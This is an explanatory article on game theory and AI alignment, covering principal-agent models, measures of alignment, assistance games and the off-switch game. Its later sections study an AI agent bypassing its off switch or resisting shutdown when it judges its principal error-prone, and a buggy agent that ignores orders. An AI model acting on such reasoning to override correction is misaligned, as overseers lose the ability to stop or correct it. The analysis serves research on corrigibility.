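# Alignment as a Game: What Game Theory Says About Agents with Different Goals

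## What does it mean to treat alignment as a game?

The alignment problem is how to get one party to act in another's interest when the two may want different things. In writing about artificial intelligence, the party that acts is usually an AI system, and the interests are those of its developers, its users or the public. Shareholders have long had the same problem with managers, and citizens with the officials they elect. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the best course for each party depends on what the others do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern first set it out in general form in 1944. Treating alignment as a game means writing down who the parties are, what each can do, what each knows and how much each values every possible outcome, and then working out how they will act.

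The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the need for such a theory by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. Someone kicking the rock has to consider its weight and the slope. Someone kicking the person must also expect the person to dodge or hit back, and the person will be forming expectations too. Most engineering resembles the first case, but game-theoretic work on alignment starts from the possibility that a capable AI system is more like the person, because its behaviour may change in response to the tests, corrections and incentives people apply to it.

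### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for what the player will do in every situation that could arise. A payoff, or utility, is a number that represents how much the player values an outcome. Payoffs need not be selfish. *Representations of Games*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, lists fairness, altruism and the good of society among the things they can include. The scale is arbitrary, so multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the player's preferences. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) build their account of alignment on this standard result in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*.

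The Prisoner's Dilemma is enough to introduce most of the other terms. In the story behind the name, a prosecutor offers each of two robbers leniency for confessing against the other. Staying silent means cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing means defecting. The payoffs below are a common choice, also used in New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

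| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do, so defecting is Row's best response to either move. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for Column.

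A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Outcomes with one defector are not equilibria either, because the cooperator can go from 0 to 1 by also defecting. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, since a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0.

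Yet both players would rather be in the top left cell than in the bottom right one. Economists call a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off a Pareto improvement, and going from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is one. Welfare, the average payoff of a stated group of players, rises with it from 1 to 3. (When one player defects alone, welfare is 2.5.)

Average welfare depends on how each player's payoffs are scaled. If all of Column's payoffs are multiplied by ten, neither player's preferences change, nor does the equilibrium. But average welfare is now highest when Row cooperates and Column defects, at 25, compared with 16.5 for mutual cooperation. Unlike identifying a Pareto improvement, measuring a group's welfare requires deciding how one player's units compare with another's, and the players' preferences alone cannot settle that.

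The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the usual credit for the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not defect in every round, and Flood and Dresher took the game as a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. John Nash replied that a hundred rounds make a different game from one round, so the experiment did not settle what is rational in a single play. He was right about that, and repeated play has a large theory of its own.

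The prisoners would still fail to cooperate if they could talk, because a promise doesn't change the numbers in the table. A player who believes the other's promise still gets 5 for breaking its own and 3 for keeping it. Taking turns doesn't help either. If Row moves first and cooperates, Column gets 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting, so it defects and Row gets nothing. Row can foresee this, so it defects and gets 1.

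### Opposed interests and shared ones

In a constant-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so no outcome is a Pareto improvement on any other and the players have nothing to negotiate about. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a tie gives both players 0, so the payoffs always sum to zero. No pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium, because at least one player would always want to switch. In equilibrium, each player chooses at random, playing each move with probability one third. Game theorists call such a random rule a mixed strategy and evaluate it by its expected payoff. In two-player constant-sum games, a sound policy is to choose the strategy whose lowest possible expected payoff is highest.

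In a common-payoff game, all players have the same payoffs. Suppose two players each choose "high" or "low". Each gets 10 if both choose high, 1 if both choose low, and nothing if they differ. Although their interests coincide completely, the game has two Nash equilibria in fixed moves, and one of them is bad. When both choose low, a player who switches alone goes from 1 to 0, so neither has a reason to switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that sensible players would surely choose high, but the definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't guarantee it.

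The Prisoner's Dilemma lies between constant-sum and common-payoff games, since the players have some common interest and some conflict. It is much less clear where an AI system and the people it serves fall in this range, and the answer affects what those people should do. A player facing an opponent in a constant-sum game hides its plans and prepares for the worst, while a player with a partner in a common-payoff game shares everything that could help the partner choose.

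### What players know, and what they can fix in advance

So far both players have known the whole table, but often a player has private information, which is something it knows and another player doesn't, such as its own goals or abilities. John Harsanyi showed in the 1960s how to include private information in the theory. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players*, players who are unsure of one another's payoffs, options or knowledge assign probabilities to the possibilities. A player's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it learns anything in the game. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* explains that in the standard version all players share one prior, as if someone had drawn each player from a population with known proportions of types.

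In the high-low game, your best move depends on your prior about your partner. Suppose there is a probability *q*, by your estimate, that your partner can only play low, and only your partner knows whether it can play high. A partner who can play high will do so if it expects you to. Playing high then gives you 10(1 − *q*) on average, and playing low gives you *q*. High is better as long as *q* is below 10/11, so you should sometimes play high even when your partner probably can't. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, your beliefs about the other player's goals don't change your best move, because defecting gives you more whatever the other player does.

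Commitment means fixing one's strategy in advance, visibly and irreversibly, so that others respond to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tells the story of Cortez, who burned his ships after landing in Mexico. His soldiers could no longer retreat, and the Aztecs, who had watched the ships burn, concluded that it was best to leave such a confident enemy alone. In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then picks its best response.

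Committing to a single move doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since the follower defects anyway, but committing to a rule can lead to cooperation. Suppose Row commits to copying Column's move. Column now gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. The commitment must be irrevocable, because once Column has cooperated, Row would get 5 by breaking its rule. If Column suspects that Row can break it, the arrangement collapses.

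### Delegating to an agent, or meeting one

Researchers have applied game theory to alignment in two ways. They model a principal, the party whose interests are meant to be served, who delegates to an agent that knows or wants something different. The agent may be a person, a firm or an AI system. They also model agents that each have their own goals and interact as equals or rivals.

The delegation model comes from economics. *Agency Theory* notes that the theory has no standard citation for its origin, but Ross's *The Economic Theory of Agency* gave it a compact mathematical form in 1973. A principal offers a fee schedule *f*, which sets pay according to the result. The agent chooses an act *a*, which together with chance (θ) produces a result *w*(*a*, θ). The agent picks the act that maximises its expected utility from the fee, *G*(*f*). The principal works out which act each schedule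 would bring about, then picks the schedule that maximises her expected utility from what is left, *U*(*w* − *f*). This is a leader-follower game, in which the principal commits to a rule and the agent responds. Ross ties the fee to the result, not the act. If pay could depend directly on the act, the principal could force whichever act she liked, and most of the problem would disappear.

Suppose a project yields 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent can work, at a cost to itself of 1, which makes success 80% likely, or it can idle, which makes success 40% likely. The principal sees only the result and offers a bonus *b* for success. Working gives the agent 0.8*b* − 1 and idling gives it 0.4*b*, so the bonus must be at least 2.5 to make working worthwhile. With a bonus of 2.5, the principal keeps 0.8 × (10 − 2.5) = 6 on average, which is more than the 4 she would get from an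 idle, unpaid agent. If she could watch the agent, she could pay it 1 for working and keep 7 on average. She therefore loses 1 because she can't watch the agent, even though it works in both cases.

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) calls such losses agency costs. These are the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guaranteeing its good conduct, and the loss that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from what would be best for the principal. Jensen and Meckling held that it is generally impossible to reduce the total to zero. They also thought the problem was very general, occurring at every level of firms, universities, unions and governments.

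In the economic theory, problems arise from two kinds of private information. The principal may be unable to observe what the agent does (hidden action, or moral hazard), as in the example, or may not know what the agent is like when she takes it on (hidden information, or adverse selection). LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that conflicting goals are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for trouble, which the word "misalignment" tends to obscure. In the idealised model, a principal who can observe everything can write a contract that makes even a selfish agent serve her. An agent with exactly her goals can still do what she does not want if it lacks information that she has.

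AI researchers began using the framework around 2016. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined value alignment as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's payoff, but only the human knows what it is, and the robot starts with a prior over the possibilities. Games of this form are now called assistance games. The researchers linked the problem to the economics of agency, where employees have desires of their own. In AI, they wrote, misalignment comes entirely from the information gap, because designers who could characterise the correct reward function could program it in.

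Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, were less sure that the difference is so fundamental. An AI system's reward function, like an employment contract, will leave things out. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points without finishing the race. Designers can in theory correct such a divergence, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that once training has begun with a particular reward, the human and the machine are in a strategic game, each acting to do well by its own reward function even at the other's expense. LaCroix still holds that an artificial agent has no values except those that people program into it. But when analyzing a game, whether the payoffs differ matters more than where they came from. The 2016 position also assumes that designers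 can install any goal they can specify, which training does not guarantee.

The model of agents meeting one another needs no principal. It goes back through the Prisoner's Dilemma to Thomas Hobbes, whose *Leviathan* (1651) argued that people who fear being cheated or attacked will strike first unless a government punishes those who break their promises. In computer science, research on cooperation among software agents goes back at least to the 1990s. Sourbut and colleagues call failures between a principal and her agent problems of control, and failures among agents problems of cooperation. They illustrate both with two self-driving cars that choose between a motorway, worth 6 to a car that has it to itself, and a beach road, worth 2. If both cars choose the motorway, congestion reduces its value to 3 for each. That is still better than the beach road, so both take the motorway and average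 3. They would average 4 if they split up, but that would not be a Pareto improvement, since the car on the beach road would fall from 3 to 2. If one of the passengers would have liked the beach road's view, there is also a control problem.

Aligning an agent with its user and getting agents with different goals to cooperate are separate problems, and solving one doesn't solve the other. If two people's interests form a Prisoner's Dilemma and each has a perfectly obedient agent, the agents will defect against each other. Each person then gets a payoff of 1, which is less than if both agents had cooperated.

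### Why the agent can be almost anything

None of these definitions mentions how a player thinks. Many theorists follow the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 redefined utility as whatever an agent's behaviour consistently makes more probable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they prefer this definition because they want the theory to cover animals, firms and countries as well as people. An action counts as chosen if an alternative was available, even if the player acted without deliberation or awareness. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* points out that a strategy can even be a computer program that controls behaviour. A theorem about games therefore applies to a neural network, or to a design nobody has built yet, as long as we can state its options, information and payoffs.

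The drawback of this generality is that, on Samuelson's reading, "agents maximise their utility" is true by definition, so no observation could refute it. A model's predictions about a particular AI system depend on the payoffs the modeller assigns, and some researchers doubt that AI systems have stable payoffs at all. The modeller also has to decide what counts as one player. The encyclopedia's list of agents includes firms, but Jensen and Meckling called it a serious mistake to treat a firm as an individual with motives. They compared a firm's behaviour to that of a market, the result of many people with conflicting aims reaching some equilibrium. Similarly, a modeller could treat a company's thousand copies of one AI model as a single player or as a thousand, and the two games may have quite different equilibria.

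## How can one measure how aligned two agents are?

Constant-sum games seem to be the most misaligned games possible, and common-payoff games the most aligned. Most games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, are in between. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), even simple two-player games nearly always contain some common interest, and only pure conflict makes cooperation impossible. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who had been working on the problem with Jacob Stavrianos, asked how to measure alignment in these intermediate games. He wanted a number that would be lowest for constant-sum games, highest for common-payoff games, and unaffected by rescaling either player's payoffs. The number could be different for each player, since A may be more aligned with B than B is with A.

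### Scarce power

The question came out of research on power. Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021) builds on Turner's earlier definition of an agent's power as, roughly, its ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. This is calculated as the highest payoff the agent could get if it had a randomly drawn goal, averaged over many draws. When there are other agents, that payoff also depends on what they do, so Stavrianos holds their strategies fixed and asks how well the agent could do against them.

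Stavrianos proved that if the players' payoffs always add up to *c*, their powers add up to at least *c*, and to exactly *c* only in a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, *c* is 0. If Row plays rock and Column plays scissors, Row can get 1 by staying with rock and Column could get 1 by switching to paper, so their powers add up to 2. Column's mistake adds to both players' powers, because Row can exploit it and Column could correct it. In equilibrium, neither can expect more than 0, so the total is 0. As players improve, such mistakes disappear, and a player can then gain power only if another loses it.

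Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, thought this was fairly obvious, since playing a constant-sum game better leaves the others less room to get what they want. Turner answered that the theorem had been a surprise, because total power had seemed certain to stay constant however people played. The theorem covers only constant-sum games, which are one end of the range. At the other end, Stavrianos suspected that players with identical payoffs could all have their greatest possible power at once. Stavrianos hoped to cover the games in between with some measure of how similar the players' payoffs are, which was the number Turner was asking for.

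### Comparing the total with an ideal

Stavrianos's next attempt compared three totals. Write *uᵢ*(*a*) for player *i*'s payoff when the players choose the combination of actions *a*. Then

Σ *uᵢ*(*a*) ≤ max over *a* of Σ *uᵢ*(*a*) ≤ Σ (max over *a* of *uᵢ*(*a*))

Stavrianos compared three totals: what the players actually get, the most they could get together, and what they would get if each could have its own favourite outcome at the same time. For mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, these totals are 2, 6 and 10. Stavrianos attributed the gap between 2 and 6 to poor coordination (the coordination gap) and the gap between 6 and 10 to misalignment (the alignment gap). In a constant-sum game, the coordination gap is always zero because every outcome has the same total. In a common-payoff game, the alignment gap is zero. For example, when both players choose low in the high-low game,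 the totals are 2, 20 and 20, so the whole shortfall comes from poor coordination.

The alignment gap is not yet a good measure, though. It doubles if all payoffs double, and it grows if the table includes an implausible windfall for one player, like a lottery win. It is also zero whenever the players share a favourite outcome, even if they disagree about all the others.

Jonas Moss, replying to Turner, turned the comparison into a ratio. Let *T* be the players' total expected payoff, *L* the lowest total in the table, and *U* the sum of each player's highest payoff (Stavrianos's right-hand total). Moss's coefficient is

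(*T* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, *L* is 2 and *U* is 10, so mutual cooperation scores (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.5. A lone defection scores 0.375, and mutual defection scores 0. No outcome scores 1, because the players can't both get 5. In a constant-sum game, every outcome scores 0.

Doubling everyone's payoffs no longer changes the score, but rescaling one player's payoffs still does, as with average welfare. If we multiply Column's payoffs by ten, mutual cooperation scores 0.56, while the outcome where Row cooperates and Column defects scores 0.9.

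### Judging one player's action

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy avoided adding payoffs together. To find how aligned B is with A, hold A's strategy fixed and look at what B's choice does to A's expected payoff:

(A's payoff − the worst B could do for A) / (the best B could do for A − the worst B could do for A)

Let B be Column in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Row cooperates, Row gets 3 or 0 depending on what Column does, so Column scores (3 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. If Row defects, Row gets 5 or 1, and Column's scores are again 1 and 0. The game is symmetric, so both players score 1 when both cooperate and 0 when both defect. When only one defects, the cooperator is fully aligned with the defector, but the defector is not aligned with the cooperator at all. Rescaling a player's payoffs doesn't change the scores, because the units cancel.

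Turner accepted this as a solution. But the formula doesn't include B's own payoffs, so a chess player who loses on purpose scores 1, although chess is a constant-sum game. Kosoy suggested that one could account for B's payoffs by assuming that B plays a best response. B then scores 0 in constant-sum games and 1 in common-payoff games, as Turner wanted, except where the formula is undefined. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, for example, A expects 0 whatever B does, so the ratio is 0/0.

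Critics objected that Kosoy's number describes a choice, not an agent. When people call an AI system aligned, they mean that it would tend to serve them across many situations. One could answer this objection by treating everything the system ever does as a single game and its entire program as its strategy. A high score would then match what people mean by "aligned", but the measure would add hardly anything to saying that they want the system's behaviour to turn out well for them.

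### Comparing the players' preferences

The correlation between the two players' payoffs is perhaps the most obvious measure. It is 1 if the payoffs rise and fall in step, and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's payoff averages 2.25 over the four cells. The products of the two players' deviations from that average add up to −10.25, and each player's squared deviations add up to 14.75, so the correlation is −10.25/14.75, or about −0.69. By this measure the game is much closer to pure conflict than to common interest.

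That figure treats all four cells as equally likely. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), which uses the same correlation for the rewards of learning agents, warns that the result partly reflects how the cells are weighted. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the correlation becomes positive if the players make the same move more than about 86% of the time and both cooperate as often as they both defect.

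Adding an option that nobody would use can also make an agent look more aligned, simply because the agent could then have done more harm. If Row gains a third action that leaves both players with −10 whatever Column does, Row has no reason to choose it, but the correlation rises from −0.69 to 0.88. Row's Kosoy score for mutual defection also rises, from 0 to 0.73, and so does Moss's coefficient.

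Correlation also doesn't show whether two agents' choices affect each other differently. Suppose Alice chooses *x* and Bob chooses *y*, each either 1 or 2, and Alice gets *y* + *x* while Bob gets *y* − *x*. Both do best by choosing 2. Bob's choice then helps Alice, but hers hurts him, and the correlation between their payoffs is 0. With more than two players, they can't all be completely opposed to one another. *The Axiom of Consent* gives −1/(*n* − 1) as the lowest correlation that *n* agents can all have with one another, which is −0.5 for three agents and about −0.01 for a hundred.

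When the agents are trained AI systems, one must also decide which payoffs to correlate. Turner later added a note to Stavrianos's article calling it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, since reward shapes what a system learns but does not necessarily become its goal. Two systems trained on perfectly correlated rewards could therefore end up with different goals.

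### Splitting a game into a shared and a competitive part

Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, split any two-player game into a common-payoff game and a constant-sum game. If *A* and *B* are the two players' payoffs, each player's shared part is (*A* + *B*)/2. What remains is (*A* − *B*)/2 for the first player and (*B* − *A*)/2 for the second. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with Row's payoff first, the split looks like this:

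| | Payoffs | Shared part | Competitive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Only Row defects** | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| **Only Column defects** | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| **Both defect** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Kalai and Kalai split the game to work out what an arbitrator should recommend. Each player gets the highest payoff in the shared game plus what they would get in the competitive game if both played it as well as possible. They call this the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best shared payoff is 3. Both players defect in the competitive game and get 0, so the coco value is 3 each.

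In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, where they can sell 40 hot dogs a day, and a beach, where they can sell 100. They split the sales if they choose the same place. The first seller makes $1 per hot dog and the second $2. Together they do best if the first goes to the airport and the second to the beach, for a total of $240, which would be $120 each if split equally. The competitive game is worth $25 to the second seller at the first's expense, so the coco value gives the first seller $95 and the second $145. Since the first seller earns only $40 at the airport, the second pays the first $55.

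This requires payoffs that the players can transfer one for one, like money. It also gives little indication of how hard cooperation would be without such payments. Demuynck, Seel and Tran (2022), in *An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games*, used the same split to measure that. They subtract each player's average payoff and calculate what share of the remaining variation (in squared payoffs) belongs to the competitive part. The index is 0 for common interest and 1 for pure conflict. Three of their example games, one of which is the hot-dog game, have the same coco value but indices of 0, 0.514 and 0.997. The Prisoner's Dilemma scores 25/29.5, or 0.85. When both players' payoffs vary equally, as they do in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the index equals (1 − *r*)/2, where *r* is the correlation between their payoffs.

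The index has some experimental support. Demuynck and colleagues applied it to an earlier study of contests in which players could spend resources fighting over a joint product. When the experimenters made fighting more decisive, the index rose from 0.236 to 0.433, and the players did spend more on fighting.

*Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) describes another way to split a game, into a potential game, which it calls aligned, and a harmonic game, which it calls anti-aligned. In a potential game, a single function tracks what each player gains by changing its own move. The Prisoner's Dilemma has such a function, with values of 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 for one defection and 3 for two, so by this division it has no anti-aligned part. Both players' incentives point the same way, towards mutual defection. This kind of alignment helps predict which outcome the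 players will reach, but it doesn't mean that the outcome will be good for them.

The bad equilibrium of the high-low game, where neither player can help the other by switching alone, brings out how differently the measures work.

| Measure | What it describes | Prisoner's Dilemma, both cooperate | Prisoner's Dilemma, both defect | High-low, both low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | One player's action | 1 | 0 | 1 |
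| Moss | The outcome for both | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Correlation | The players' preferences | −0.69 | −0.69 | 1 |

### Whether the payoffs leave anything to measure

Some people who answered Turner thought the question was confused. On the standard reading, payoffs already include any concern for the other player. Someone who cooperates out of kindness was therefore never in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and has no alignment beyond what is already in their payoffs.

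The objection does not affect correlation or the Kalai split, because a table of utilities still contains two sets of preferences to compare. It is stronger against Kosoy's measure, which allows B to act against its own payoffs. Turner replied that payoffs describe how good an outcome is for a player, and that a player can have preferences without always acting on them rationally. This reply is reasonable for agents that make mistakes, but if an agent reliably acts against its payoffs, the modeller has probably given it the wrong ones.

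If the numbers in the table are amounts of money, one can also measure how much each player cares about the other's money. Suppose each values it at *w* times its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is then worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5, so a player cooperates if *w* is at least 2/3. If *w* is 1, both players have the same payoffs (6, 5, 5 and 2), and the dilemma becomes a common-payoff game.

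*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) uses a similar threshold to measure the game itself. The threshold is the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep, passing the rest to each other, while still resolving the dilemma. In this game it is 60%, because 40/60 is the same 2/3. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the idea to games that unfold over many steps. These thresholds measure how much the rewards would have to change before self-interest led to cooperation, which is useful if you can change them.

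### Cooperation without alignment

In 1970 the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed an index of conflict of interest, based on how much of what two players want is incompatible. He expected a higher index to make conflictful behaviour more likely, other things being equal. Hausken (2007), in *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria*, objected that a higher index need not do so. Suppose two players each want a different equilibrium, and one of them no longer loses anything by holding out. Axelrod's index rises, but the other player can see that its opponent will hold out, so it gives way and there is no fight.

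Another respondent to Turner made a similar point with an example in which an AI system and a person can steal from each other. At first the AI is much stronger. It steals, gaining 2 while the person loses 10, and the person doesn't dare steal because the AI would kill them in retaliation. Then the person becomes just as strong, and each can now steal from the other with the same payoffs. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if both reason in a way that leads them to cooperate with similar reasoners, the AI stops stealing. Its Kosoy score goes from 0 to 1, although its goals haven't changed.

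The respondent proposed instead to rank B's actions by how good they are for A and by how good they are for B, assuming A chooses second, and to measure how similar the two rankings are. On this measure, the AI scores −1 both before and after the person grows stronger. Sourbut and colleagues similarly separate alignment from capability in their delegation games. Kosoy's score correctly reflects that the person is better off once the AI stops stealing. But a person deciding whether to rely on the AI also needs to know what it would do if the balance of power shifted back, and with these payoffs it would start stealing again.

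## What if the agent wants what the principal wants but does not know what that is?

A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could learn to want coffee for itself, which would not help anyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to distinguish the assistance game from inverse reinforcement learning, an older method in which a machine works out a person's goals from their behaviour. In an assistance game, the agent always tries to get the principal what she wants, and only its estimate of what she wants changes.

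### How an assistance game works

The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both actions. A parameter θ, which only the principal knows, stands for her preferences. In every round both players observe the state, act and see what the other did. The reward they share depends on the state, the two actions and θ. They try to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

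The principal teaches and the agent learns because both gain from it, though these rules require neither. Suppose the principal makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the agent then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the agent starts out treating all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Let the true value be 0.49, so the principal slightly prefers staples.

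If the principal acts as though she were alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The agent can infer only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each item instead, she gets 1, but the agent concludes that she is indifferent between them and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She loses 0.02 on the items she makes and gains 4.1 on the items the agent makes.

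Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to prove that acting as if alone is not always a best response for the principal. In the equilibrium they found, the principal makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). An agent that expects people to pursue only their own immediate reward will therefore misread anyone who is trying to teach it. The researchers also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid from an algorithm's demonstrations. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the robot later lost less reward after demonstrations designed to teach than after ones that went straight for the highest reward.

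The best pair of strategies is easier to find in an assistance game than in most games with private information, where each player has to reason about everything the other might have seen. In an assistance game, θ is the only private information, so we can replace the two players with an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. In each round, the coordinator gives the agent an action and gives the principal a rule that assigns an action to each value of θ. This turns the game into a planning problem for one decision-maker who can't observe the whole state (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP). With 100 world states and 10 possible values of θ, the planning problem has 1,000 hidden states. The reduction also implies that the agent can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its beliefs about θ.

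POMDPs are still difficult to solve, and no coordinator exists. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that programming both players to follow a joint plan is infeasible when one of them is a human. Two players who want exactly the same thing can still fail to coordinate, as in the high-low game.

### The off-switch game

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that agents with almost any goal have a reason to resist shutdown, since an agent that is off can't achieve its goal. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether uncertainty about the goal could make an agent corrigible without special programming.

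The agent is considering an action whose value the principal knows but the agent doesn't. It can bypass the off switch and act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the principal to allow it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the principal with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the agent defers, a principal who never errs will allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad, which yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The agent defers because it wants only what is best for the principal, and she will switch it off only when that is better for her.

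If she errs with probability *p*, she allows a good action with probability 1 − *p* and a bad one with probability *p*, so deferring yields 6(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 6 − 10*p*. When *p* is 0.4, this equals 2, the same as the agent gets by bypassing her. Above that error rate, the agent does better by bypassing her. If she decides by tossing a coin, for example, deferring yields only 1.

The more confident the agent is that the action is good, the more reliable she has to be:

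| Probability that the action is good | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from acting at once** | 2 | 8 | 9.8 | 10 |
| **Payoff from deferring, if she never errs** | 6 | 9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| **Error rate at which deferring stops paying** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |

With these stakes, deferring beats acting only if the principal makes mistakes less often than the agent would by going ahead. An agent that is certain the action is good gets 10 by acting and 10(1 − *p*) by deferring, so deferring is no better than acting if the principal is perfect, and worse otherwise. Similarly, an agent that is certain the action is bad can't do better than switching itself off.

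Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that deferring to a principal who never makes mistakes is always at least as good as the alternatives, and strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. They compared this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. They modeled principals who do make mistakes as more likely to make them when little is at stake. They also gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

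Whether the agent should defer also depends on which kind of mistake the principal makes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the error rate to depend on whether the action is good. If the principal blocks good actions with probability *b* and allows bad ones with probability *l*, deferring yields 6 − 6*b* − 4*l* in the example. If she approves everything (*b* = 0, *l* = 1), deferring yields 2, the same as acting at once, so the agent has no reason to bypass her. An overcautious principal who blocks every bad action (*l* = 0) gives the agent a reason to bypass her if she also blocks more than two thirds of good ones.

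In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making the agent more uncertain than that might keep it deferential, but would also make it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

The result also assumes that waiting for the principal doesn't reduce the payoff and that the principal is the agent's only source of information. If waiting reduces the payoff by more than 4 in the example, the agent should act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that if the agent can find out the action's value in some other way, it may do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs to and then decide for itself. An agent that keeps learning about its principal moves to the right in the table and has less and less reason to defer.

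### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

That may not matter if the agent's growing confidence is justified, since an agent that overrides only mistakes serves its principal well. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this conditional obedience is a feature or a bug. It may be a bug because people want an off switch mainly for when something has gone wrong with the agent, possibly including its beliefs about what they want.

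Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being good, but the agent believes the chance is 99%. The principal errs 5% of the time. The agent calculates that deferring has an expected payoff of 9.4 and acting 9.8, so it acts. The true expected payoffs are 5.5 for deferring and 2 for acting.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, worked out such a failure for an agent with a programming error. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the principal, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. One agent in ten has a sign error in its reward function that makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. A faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the principal orders and however much it learns about her preferences. She therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers her expected payoff by 2.5. In the other cases she can gain at most 2, so no strategy gives her a positive expected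 payoff.

It helps to program the agent to obey any shutdown order, whatever it believes. Merely giving it the option to shut down doesn't help, because a faulty agent sees no reason to use it. If the agent must obey, the principal can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it does something else, for an average payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But this works only if the agent can't avoid situations where she can press the button. Carey considered rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes sound agents shut down as well, so nothing gets done. A reward exactly equal to what the agent expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the button would leave it worse off, but fails if avoiding the button would leave it even slightly better off.

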